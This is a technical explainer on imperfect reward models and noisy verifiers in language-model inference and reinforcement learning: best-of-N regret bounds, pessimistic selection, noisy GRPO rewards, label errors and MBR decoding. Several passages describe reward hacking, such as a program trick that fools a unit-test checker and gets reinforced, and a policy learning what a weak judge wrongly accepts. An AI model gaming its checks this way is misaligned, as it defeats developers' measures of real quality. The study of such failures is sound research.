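Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how well any method could do with an imperfect reward model. The method can sample outputs for a prompt from the base policy and use their scores and their probabilities under that policy, but it has no access to the true reward. Its regret is its shortfall in true reward compared with a target policy that produces good outputs.

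Two quantities limit the result. The first, ε², is the reward model's mean squared error over outputs from the base policy. The second is coverage, which describes how readily the base policy produces what the target policy would:

C = average of π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) over outputs y drawn from the target policy π*

A low C means good coverage. If the base policy answers correctly 5% of the time and the target policy gives those same correct answers 100% of the time, then C = 20.

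Huang and colleagues show that for any method there are problems on which regret is at least ¼√(C·ε²). With C = 20 and a typical error ε of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.11. Regret can be this large because ε² is an average over everything the base policy produces, and correct answers make up only 5% of it. If all the error falls on them, each can be underrated by 0.45 while the reward model still looks accurate on average. More sampling doesn't help, because every new correct answer is underrated by the same amount.

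Best-of-N has a further weakness. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, its regret is at most

C · log(1/ε) / N + √( N · ε² )

The first term falls as N grows, because the samples are more likely to include a good output. The second term rises, because best-of-N can make a rare output up to N times as probable, which gives any error in its score up to N times as much weight. With ε = 0.1, the second term is 0.2 at N = 4 and 0.8 at N = 64.

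Huang and colleagues construct problems where the regret of best-of-N grows like √(N·ε²), up to logarithmic factors. This shows that best-of-N can get worse as N grows, which an upper bound alone would not show. They also show that even with the best choice of N, regret can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the lower limit for any method is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, the two values are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. These results describe worst cases, so they are compatible with the normal-error example, in which best-of-N keeps improving as N grows.

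Best-of-N comes close to the general limit if the largest value of π*/π₀ is bounded, which is a stricter condition than bounding its average, and if N is chosen well for each prompt.

### Selecting pessimistically

In best-of-N, N controls both how many outputs the method sees and how aggressively it selects among them. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which adds a parameter β for caution:

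1. Draw N outputs from the base policy and score them.
2. Find a threshold λ such that the weights w = max{ 0, (score − λ)/β } average 1 over the N outputs.
3. Go through the outputs in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

Suppose four outputs score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. With β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.1 and the weights are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, so the target probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With β = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.6 and the weights become 3, 1, 0 and 0, so the top two outputs get 75% and 25%. Best-of-N would always return the first output.

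An extremely high score can therefore raise an output's probability only by a limited factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, the weight never exceeds about 1/β, however large N becomes, whereas under best-of-N it can reach N. The weights come from replacing the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, which depends on the average squared ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the base policy's. This average is the coverage, so the penalty grows with the damage that a given average error could do.

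With β set to ε/√C, the algorithm's regret matches the general limit up to a constant, and drawing more samples never raises the regret above the guaranteed level. In practice nobody knows ε or C for a new prompt, so β needs tuning.

The experiments used questions with checkable answers from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, with four reward models and up to four base policies. For each prompt, Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses and drew repeated subsamples from them. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy, Phi-3-Mini, at N = 8,192:

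| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Pessimism helped most clearly with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N had fallen below the base policy. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses the best β found but fixes N at a value that may be far too high for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues suggest that right-or-wrong tasks leave little room for improvement, because the average and largest values of π*/π₀ coincide on such tasks. They expect a larger advantage on tasks such as grading whole proofs, which they did not test.

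### What the usual defences give up

A KL penalty discourages a rare correct answer as much as an equally rare exploit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the base policy produces one useless output with probability one in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds about 10 points to the average reward at a KL divergence of only 0.006, so the policy looks far better but is almost identical to the base policy. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality,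 and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence they found for 1% of outputs would have raised average reward by less than 0.03 points while adding about 13 units of KL divergence. These results are reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed scores do not show that the errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably are not independent.

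Best-of-N is less prone to this failure because it can pick only from outputs it has sampled. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of reward tails, the reward from best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N, so a small divergence cannot produce an enormous score.

A smaller N is the simplest protection, but it makes a correct answer less likely to be among the samples. If the base policy is right 5% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer is 19% with 4 samples and 96% with 64. A cap on N should therefore apply only where more samples do harm. Gui, Shao and colleagues chose caps using half of each set of labelled responses and tested them on the other half. Compared with always using N = 32, the caps raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six problem cases but by 0.9 points over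 all 65 cases. An ordinary measure of ranking accuracy identified the cases that needed a cap about as well as their new measure of the top scores.

Those caps require outputs labeled right or wrong. Yano and colleagues propose a method that needs no labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to correct answers. It then estimates N* and stops sampling early if necessary. If the reward model prefers wrong answers on some prompt, the assumption fails and the method would treat the wrong answers as the correct ones.

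Ensembles score each output with several reward models, usually taking the average or the lowest score. Averaging removes only the errors that the models do not share. In the normal example at N = 64, five models with independent errors would raise the winner's quality from 1.66 to 2.14. If all five share half of the error variance, quality would rise only to 1.85, or to 1.91 with an unlimited number of models. Reward models trained on the same labels or built on the same language model are likely to share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

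Averaging does not reduce the Cauchy errors, because the average of five independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single one. Taking the lowest or the median score works better for these errors, because one model's extremely high score no longer decides which output wins. But taking the lowest score also rejects good outputs that a single model underrates. All three methods require the developer to train and run several reward models, and none can correct a mistake that all the models learned from the same labels.

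## When a noisy reward slows training and when it reverses it

In best-of-N, a wrong score matters once, when it decides which output the user sees, but training returns to the same prompt many times. Suppose a checker accepts the mistranslation "it finishes in three minutes" on one pass through the data and rejects it on the next nine. The nine rejections outweigh the one acceptance, and the policy learns the right translation slightly later than it would have without the error. If the checker accepts the mistranslation on every pass, more training reinforces the mistake.

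An occasional slip like this is a random error, while a mistake that recurs for the same prompt or kind of output is a persistent error. Some studies of noisy rewards from 2025 and 2026 found that training survives a great deal of noise, and others found that noise ruins it. The disagreement seems to come partly from the kind of error they studied.

### The gap between good and bad outputs

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how a checker's errors affect GRPO on a single prompt. The checker gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It can pass a wrong output (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative). The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that a correct output passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that a wrong one passes. The probability that the policy produces a wrong output is p.

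1. The average reward is q = (1 − p)·TPR + p·FPR.
2. A reward that is always 0 or 1 and averages q has a standard deviation of σ = √( q(1 − q) ).
3. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. A good output's advantage therefore averages (TPR − q)/σ, and a bad output's averages (FPR − q)/σ.
4. Subtracting one from the other cancels q:

advantage gap = ( TPR − FPR ) / σ = J / σ

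J is the checker's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Statisticians call it Youden's index, from a 1950 paper on rating diagnostic tests. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs at the same rate, and negative for one that passes bad outputs at a higher rate than good ones.

Suppose half the outputs are bad, and the checker passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The difference between these pass rates is J = 0.7, the overall pass rate is q = 0.45, and the standard deviation of the reward is σ = 0.497. Good outputs get an average advantage of +0.70 and bad ones −0.70, a gap of 1.41. With a perfect checker, the averages are +1 and −1, a gap of 2. The noisy checker still pushes the policy in the right direction, but only about 70% as strongly.

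Now suppose the checker passes 50% of the good outputs and 60% of the bad ones. J is −0.1, q is 0.55 and the gap is −0.20. Good outputs get a slightly negative advantage on average, so each update makes them a little less likely.

For the simplest case, with one kind of good output and one kind of bad, Rad and colleagues turn the gap into a rate of change:

dp/dt = −η · ( J / σ ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. The last factor is small when nearly all outputs are good or nearly all are bad, because the policy then has few contrasts to learn from and its probabilities respond weakly to each update. Every other factor on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. If J is positive, the share of bad outputs falls toward zero from any starting point below 100%. If J is negative, it rises toward 100%. If J is zero, the share drifts at random.

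While J stays positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, which is the result the paper's title refers to. Rad and colleagues give a rule of thumb that J = 0.5 requires about twice as many steps, but their formulas imply a larger slowdown late in training. With the 80% and 10% rates from the example, the push is 70% as strong as with clean rewards when half the outputs are bad, but only 47% as strong when a tenth are bad. With clean rewards, the share of bad outputs eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. With any false negatives, it falls only as 1/t, so cutting the last errors tenfold takes ten times as long, rather than about three times.

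### What the model assumes

The derivation assumes that what the policy learns on one prompt doesn't affect another, that the checker's errors are independent, and that updates are small and use fresh samples. It also uses the exact mean and standard deviation of the rewards, whereas training estimates them from a group of 8 or 16 outputs. Rad and colleagues show that this estimation adds random fluctuations, which shrink as 1/√G for a group of G outputs. As before, the policy must sometimes produce a good output.

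The derivation also leaves out the KL penalty. When J is negative, adding the penalty keeps the policy from producing only bad outputs, but the policy still ends up worse than the base policy.

The assumption most likely to fail is that all good outputs share one error rate and all bad outputs share another. Suppose a checker passes 90% of correct programs, 5% of ordinary wrong ones, and every program that uses a particular trick to fool it. If the policy produces correct programs half the time and the trick 1% of the time, J is about 0.83, which looks excellent. But the trick earns the highest average reward, so with enough training it can displace the correct programs. As the policy uses the trick more often, the false-positive rate rises and J eventually turns negative, but measuring J at the start of training would not reveal this.

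### Testing the change of sign

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, using GRPO with 8 outputs per problem and no KL penalty. They used unit tests to determine whether each program was correct, then flipped each verdict with a chosen probability. The table gives accuracy on 594 held-out problems after two passes through the training data, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was 12.8%.

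| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Accuracy follows J, and training starts to do harm when J drops below zero. The collapse is surprisingly large. If every problem had the average success rate, the push at J = −0.1 would initially be only about a fifteenth as strong as with clean rewards, yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points in the time that clean training gained 8. Rad and colleagues suggest that the deteriorating policy wrote longer outputs, which hit the length limit and received a reward of zero even if they were on the way to a correct answer. These false negatives would lower J further.

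The runs did not confirm the prediction that noisy training reaches the same final accuracy. They stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind the clean one.

At J = 0.3, rejecting 70% of correct programs did less harm than accepting 70% of wrong ones. The gap formula predicts this when most outputs are wrong. At a success rate of 12.8%, the false negatives make passes rare, so σ is small and the gap is 1.56. The false positives let 74% of outputs pass, and the gap is 0.68. Accounting for groups of only 8 outputs brings the two gaps closer, to about 0.75 and 0.60. Rad and colleagues instead connect the result with how quickly errors disappear late in training, but by that argument the checker without false negatives should have done better, and it did worse.

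### Errors that a whole group shares

A checker's errors can also be correlated. A faulty unit test misjudges every program it runs on, and a crash in the testing software may spoil the results for a whole group. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared four patterns of error on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. They trained on 374 problems, with 16 outputs per problem, and evaluated on 90 others with the correct tests.

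The table gives the final scores for two models when each pattern occurred at a rate of 10%:

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| One test result for one output | 0.852 | 0.864 |
| All test results for one output | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, for every output in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Every test result in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |

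Errors shared by the whole group did less harm than errors that affected outputs separately. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

GRPO's normalization gives a reason to expect it. Flipping every result in a group turns each reward r into 1 − r. The mean m becomes 1 − m and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. In the earlier example, rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 gave the first translation an advantage of +1.34. After a flip, the rewards are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and its advantage is −1.34. If flips happen with probability p (now the noise rate), the expected advantage is

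(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A

With p = 0.3, the first translation's expected advantage is 0.4 × 1.34, or 0.54. The other advantages shrink by the same factor, so the average update points in the same direction as it would without noise. This holds for any p below 0.5.

Errors that strike outputs separately shrink the average reward just as whole-group flips do, but they also add spread within the group, and GRPO divides by that spread. Suppose 90% of outputs are correct and 10% of verdicts are wrong, so that J is 0.8 in both cases. Whole-group flips leave the standard deviation at 0.30, for an expected gap of 2.67. Separate flips raise it to 0.38, which reduces the gap to 2.08. The difference is greater in a group of 16 outputs that are all correct, which should produce no update. A whole-group flip leaves all 16 rewards equal and every advantage at zero. Separate flips make at least one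 correct output look wrong in 81% of such groups, and the resulting updates come entirely from these errors.

Plesner and colleagues ran their most thorough experiment on whole-group flips, training Qwen3 8B three to six times at each noise rate. They averaged the scores from two fixed points late in training so that they wouldn't be selecting each run's best score. Without noise, the score was 0.890. At 20% noise it was 0.6 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval: 2.9 lower to 1.8 higher), and at 30% it was 2.0 points lower (4.2 lower to 0.2 higher). The measured losses up to 30% noise are small, but the experiment can't rule out losses of several points.

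The score dropped by 8.4 points at 40% noise. The policy could still solve most of the same problems, but less reliably. Its single-attempt solve rate peaked at 0.756, compared with 0.814 for clean training, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts was the same.

At 50% noise, the expected advantage from the tests is zero, and the late score averaged only 0.355 and varied enormously between runs. The reward still carried some information, because the noise did not affect the 0.25 penalty for outputs without a proper code block. The policy could therefore learn to produce code blocks, and some of its improvement at lower noise rates may also have come from formatting rather than better programming.

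The factor (1 − 2p) describes the average update only under certain conditions, and it leaves out the clipping rule and the format penalty. It also doesn't directly give the learning speed, because the Adam optimizer rescales updates by their recent size. A small check on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, showed a similar tolerance for noise. The best score was 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30% whole-group noise. That check used a different training algorithm and a single run per setting.

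Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but their design could not show which kind of error is worse. One random draw decided whether all passes in a group became fails, and another decided whether all fails became passes. If only one of these happened, every reward in the group was the same and the policy learned nothing from it. If both happened, every advantage changed sign. Swapping the two rates does not change how likely these outcomes are, apart from negligible effects of the format penalty.

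### When a language model is the checker

In all these experiments, the errors were redrawn whenever a prompt came up again. Plesner and colleagues also tried a more realistic source of error by asking a language model to predict whether each program would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, against 0.900 with clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and the score had fallen to 0.652 by the end of training.

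Both judges accepted more than 90% of the test results that should have passed, but the smaller judge was wrong more often when it accepted. During that run, its scores for the policy's programs rose while the true scores fell, the same pattern as in overoptimisation. The judges ran at temperature 0, without deliberate randomness, so an identical program would normally get an identical verdict. Their errors were therefore closer to persistent errors than to random ones.

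The comparison doesn't prove that false positives caused the decline. There was one run per judge, and each judge scored the outputs of a different policy, so part of the difference in their accuracy may reflect the outputs they scored. Still, the result is a reason for caution in applying the 30% figure to model judges. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time may harm training far more than random flips of 20% of the rewards, because the policy can learn which outputs the judge wrongly accepts.

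### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the checker errs, it seems natural to adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Write a for the false-positive rate and b for the false-negative rate. The backward correction replaces the reward r with

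( r − a ) / ( 1 − a − b )

The correction divides by J, which is 0.7 when a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. A pass then becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. A correct output passes 80% of the time and a wrong output 10% of the time, so their corrected rewards average 1 and 0, the same as the clean rewards. But dividing by a small J magnifies every fluctuation, so at J = 0.1 a pass and a fail differ by 10.

The forward correction needs only b. It gives a pass the weight b and a fail the weight b − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The weight of a correct output averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and that of a wrong output averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, training makes wrong outputs less probable, and correct ones become more probable because the probabilities add up to one.

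Neither correction has any effect if a developer feeds the new rewards into GRPO, because GRPO's advantages don't depend on the level or scale of the rewards. Rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 give the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the advantages.

Even so, both corrections only shift and rescale the checker's verdicts. In the example, the forward weight is r − 0.8. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the average policy gradient, so under fixed error rates the average gradient from the uncorrected reward already points in the same direction as the clean gradient and is J times as large. The corrections can change how much the updates vary and how much weight each prompt gets, but they don't identify which verdicts are wrong.

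In the experiments, both corrections nevertheless outperformed uncorrected training on mathematics when random errors occurred at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and they came close to training on clean rewards. The forward correction worked about equally well when Cai and colleagues gave it false-negative rates from 0.1 to 0.3. That fits the algebra, since a wrong rate changes only the constant. The backward correction did worse when they overestimated the error rates.

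They also tested the forward correction on the real errors of a rule-based mathematics checker. They had a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected outputs and used the results to estimate b during training. Across four policies, average accuracy was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the rule-based checker alone.

One of their results is hard to reconcile with the theory. They set the false-positive rate at 20% and the false-negative rate at 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, so J was always positive, at either 0.75 or 0.35. Yet uncorrected training lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. Removing bias by shifting the reward can't explain a gain that large. The corrected runs also bypassed GRPO's group normalization, which may explain part of the difference.

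### The dispute over wrong labels

A checker that compares answers with a stored label can work perfectly and still give bad rewards if the label is wrong. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that training on entirely wrong labels still improved mathematical reasoning considerably. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, put the reported gains on MATH-500 at up to 24%, with a result within 5% of training on correct labels. Shao and colleagues suggested that training brought out reasoning patterns the model had already learned in pretraining.

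Zhu and Kang examined a random sample of 20 labels and found that 8 were correct, although all of them were supposed to be wrong. The labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model later trained on them, that had been marked wrong. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original dataset listed only one. In other cases the checking software had failed to recognise the right answer in a different form.

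To remove such cases, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem. Checking software and a second language model then compared those answers with the supposedly wrong labels. A manual check of 100 examples from the final round found no mistakes in the model's judgments of whether answers were equivalent. The process removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong labels. Compared with training on correct labels, accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500, 10.0% lower on the AIME competition problems and 8.5% lower on the AMC ones. A reward just for putting an answer in the required box did about as well as the wrong labels, or better. Training on random numbers as labels was far worse and left accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% below the base policy's.

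Improved algorithms did not close the gap between training on noisy labels and training on clean ones. Zhu and Kang made half the labels wrong and tried five alternatives to plain GRPO, including Dr. GRPO and the forward correction, which they supplied with the true noise rates. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2% on every benchmark, and all ended 3.1% to 7.3% below GRPO with clean labels.

Real annotation errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang found that 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, needed correcting. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original labels. They measured accuracy on a separately corrected test set, so the difference does not come from errors in the test.

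These results weaken the claim that label quality hardly matters, but they don't refute everything in *Spurious Rewards*. After the cleaning, the policy trained on wrong labels was still somewhat more accurate than the base policy when each answered once, but it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems when each had several attempts. The single-attempt gain may come largely from formatting, since the format reward produced as much improvement without any labels. For mathematics, this evidence comes from only one model.

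### Does J have to be positive on every prompt?

Zhu and Kang object that studies with randomly flipped rewards misrepresent the usual checkers, which apply fixed rules. Combined with the analysis of J, this objection suggests that J has to be positive on each prompt, not just on average, which would reconcile the findings. This is an inference from these papers, and none of them tests it directly.

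GRPO compares outputs only with others for the same prompt. Suppose the policy gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers the rest of the time. If the label is that common wrong answer, no correct outputs pass and half of the wrong ones do, so J is −0.5 and the advantage gap is −1.09. Every pass through the data then pushes the policy away from the right answer. If the other nine prompts in a set of ten have correct labels, J averages 0.85, but this high average does not change the direction of training on the tenth prompt. The policy is also pushed away from the right answer when the label is a wrong answer that most of its own samples agree on.

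Whole-group flips at a rate of 10% also produce misleading rewards for one prompt in ten, but the affected prompts change from pass to pass. Over many passes, each prompt gets nine correct sets of rewards for every reversed one, so its J averages 0.8.

This would explain why the loss grows so differently under the two kinds of noise. With random flips, it should stay small until the noise rate approaches 50% and then grow sharply, as Plesner and colleagues observed. With fixed wrong labels, it should grow steadily with the share of wrong labels, as Zhu and Kang found. Their loss rose from 1.5% with a tenth of the labels wrong to 9.8% with all of them wrong, and every level caused some loss. The prediction holds even where random noise does more harm. At 50%, whole-group flips prevented the policy from learning most of what it could about programming, while wrong labels on half the prompts,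 which left the other half correctly labeled, caused a loss of only a few percent.

It would also explain why the forward correction failed to help, since shifting and rescaling the rewards by the average error rate leaves the direction wrong on every mislabelled prompt. The training records are also consistent with this explanation. The policy received about 2.5 times as much reward on the wrong labels as on the correct ones because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give, and J is most negative in that situation.

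In Zhu and Kang's experiments, random numbers used as labels did much more harm than the model's own wrong answers. This is harder to explain. If the policy never gives the labelled answer, all its outputs fail, J is zero and it learns nothing from the prompt, so random numbers should have done less harm. They may have done more because a lone accidental match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, so the policy could learn to guess from a few lucky matches. Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation.

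The improvement over the base policy is also hard to explain, because if J was zero or negative on every prompt, single-attempt accuracy should have stayed the same or fallen. But J describes each prompt in isolation, and training on one prompt changes how the policy answers others. The policy could have learned wrong answers to the training problems and still scored better on the test, because a habit such as putting the answer in a box carries over to new problems, while a particular wrong answer mostly does not. The same limitation applies to the BIRD results, where a faulty query can also return the same result as the correct one on a given database. Some of the 372 wrong labels may therefore have given correct rewards.

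The inference would be easy to test by training the same policy twice on the same prompts at the same error rate, with the errors redrawn on every pass in one run and fixed for each prompt in the other. None of the four papers includes this comparison.

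## Choosing an output by agreement among samples

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding compares several of the policy's outputs for one prompt and returns the one that agrees best with the rest. It doesn't require a reward model, unit tests or stored answers, and like best-of-N, it leaves the policy's weights unchanged.

In statistical decision theory, the Bayes risk of a decision is its expected loss. Here the decision is which output to return, and the loss is the negative of its utility. Ideally, the utility function would compare each output with the answers people would give, weighted by how often they would give them. Nobody knows those frequencies, so MBR decoding puts the policy's own outputs in their place and looks for the output y that maximises

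E[ u(y, y′) ], with y′ drawn from the policy

Averaging over every possible text is impossible, so the procedure works from samples:

1. Draw G outputs for the prompt.
2. Compute the utility u(yᵢ, yⱼ) of every output against every output in the group, including itself.
3. Average the results for each output: s(yᵢ) = [ u(yᵢ, y₁) + … + u(yᵢ, y_G) ] / G.
4. Return the output with the highest average.

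This average is the output's consensus score. Including the comparison of an output with itself doesn't affect the ranking, as long as every output has the same utility against itself. In papers on MBR decoding, y′ is called a pseudo-reference because it takes the place of a gold reference.

Step 2 takes G² comparisons, or 16 for 4 outputs and 4,096 for 64. These take little compute if the utility function measures word overlap, but if it is a language model, 30 outputs require 900 calls per prompt. Jinnai (2025), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, points to faster algorithms that need on the order of G log G comparisons, and suggests starting with a few samples and doubling the number until the chosen output stops changing.

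### Three similar mistakes against one right answer

Suppose the policy produces four Japanese translations of "3 minutes to go...", and a utility function compares them as follows:

| | A | B | C | D | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.625 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.425 |

A scores highest because it is close to both B and C, and D scores lowest because it resembles none of the others. If D is あと3分, and A, B and C are three ways of writing "it finishes in three minutes", then MBR decoding returns a mistranslation and ranks the only correct output last.

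More samples would not help. If the policy produces the four translations equally often, their scores settle at the values in the table as G grows. If the mistranslations are as common as each other, D would score highest only when the policy produced it more than 46% of the time.

### Majority voting as a special case

If the utility is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't, an output's consensus score is the share of samples with the same answer. MBR decoding then returns the most common answer, which is the same as majority voting. On mathematics problems, the comparison usually covers only the final answers, not the reasoning before them.

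Voting makes the policy's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the policy is right 60% of the time. A vote among 3 samples is then right 65% of the time, among 15 samples 79%, and among 65 samples about 95%. If the policy is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 35%, 21% and 5% of the time.

Exact matching fails on longer texts because two samples rarely match word for word. Every output then scores 1/G and the vote is a tie. A graded utility gives credit for near matches, but this also lets similar mistakes raise each other's scores. In the translation example, exact matching would return D once the policy produced it more than 25% of the time, since A, B and C would each be less common. With the graded utility, the policy would have to produce D 46% of the time.

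### From speech recognition to language models

Text generators traditionally looked for the most probable output, usually with beam search, which extends several partial outputs at once and keeps the most probable ones. Jinnai reports that Goel and Byrne proposed MBR decoding for speech recognition in 2000 and used beam search only to supply the candidates. Kumar and Byrne applied it to matching words between two languages in 2002 and to machine translation in 2004.

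Neural systems revived interest in choosing outputs by agreement, because their most probable outputs could be empty, repetitive or poor. Eikema and Aziz argued in 2020 against relying on the most probable translation, and in later work they found that random samples were better candidates than beam search outputs. Other groups then replaced word overlap with learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET, and more recently with language models acting as judges.

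The most probable output can be wrong when the right meaning can be worded in many ways. Suppose a policy gives the right meaning 60% of the time, spread evenly over six wordings, and one particular wrong translation 15% of the time. The wrong translation is the most probable single text. Now suppose the utility is 1 between identical texts, 0.9 between two different wordings of the right meaning, and 0.2 between any other two texts. Each right wording then has an expected utility of 0.63, compared with 0.32 for the wrong translation.

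Choosing by agreement works because the right outputs resemble each other more than the wrong ones do. When the policy's errors are all similar, as in the table above, the same averaging favours the error.

### What the guarantee covers

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give conditions under which the chosen output approaches the best one. They define the best output, y*, as the one with the highest average utility against the answers people would give. The regret is how far the chosen output falls short of y* by that same measure. Their argument links the two outputs in a chain:

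1. The average utility of y* against human answers is close to its average against the policy's outputs, if the policy writes much as people do.
2. That second average is close to the estimate from G samples, if G is large.
3. The chosen output has an estimate at least as high as that of y*, because MBR decoding picks the highest.
4. Its estimate is in turn close to its average against all of the policy's outputs, and so to its average against human answers.

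Two of the gaps in this chain come from sampling and two from the difference between the policy and people. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 3 · √( log(1/δ) / G ) + (36/G) · √( d log d ) + 2 · W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the policy's distribution and the human one. It measures how far, at minimum, probability must move between texts to make the two distributions match. The distance between two texts limits how much moving probability from one to the other can change any utility. The proof assumes that the utility is the inner product of two embeddings, each a list of d numbers representing a text, with d at least 4. A version of BERTScore, which compares texts token by token, meets this condition, but COMET and MetricX do not. The third step of the chain also requires y* to be among the candidates, but in practice MBR decoding can return only an output it has sampled.

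For large G, the sampling error shrinks as 1/√G, so doubling the number of samples cuts it by about 30%, and halving it takes four times as many. But the bound is too loose to indicate the size of the error at practical values of G. With 768-dimensional embeddings and δ = 0.05, the two sampling terms are 0.65 and 40 at G = 64, although no utility can exceed 1. Together they fall below 1 only at about 2,900 samples. Ichihara and colleagues note that they haven't shown their bounds to be tight. They say that determining how tight the bounds are requires a lower bound on regret, which they leave to future work.

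The last term, 2W, doesn't shrink with more samples. If everyone would translate the line as あと3分, D has an average utility of 1 against human answers and A has 0.3. Choosing A gives a regret of 0.7 however large G becomes. Jinnai gives a milder example of a model that tends to write sentences that are too short. MBR decoding then picks a typical output, which is also too short.

### What errors in the utility do to the choice

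So far the utility function has been correct, but real ones make mistakes. Ichihara and colleagues bound the effect with the largest error on any pair of samples, and this part of their bound never disappears. A worst case can't show which errors matter, so it helps to split the error into parts. Let the measured utility be

u(y, y′) + b(y) + e(y, y′)

Here b(y) is an error that output y carries into every comparison, for example because the utility function overrates long texts. The other error, e(y, y′), is specific to the pair. If the pair errors are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, averaging over G comparisons gives

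error in the consensus score = b(y) + an average error with standard deviation σ/√G

With σ = 0.2, the second part has a standard deviation of 0.10 at G = 4 and 0.025 at G = 64. An error that depended only on y′ would shift every candidate's score equally, so it would not affect the choice.

Consensus has an advantage over a reward model, which normally makes the same error each time it scores the same output. A utility function may also repeat its error on the same pair, but each new sample forms a new pair, so the errors can still average out. They average out less well when the samples are alike. If 64 samples contain only 8 distinct texts, each equally often, the standard deviation of the average error at σ = 0.2 is 0.07 rather than 0.025.

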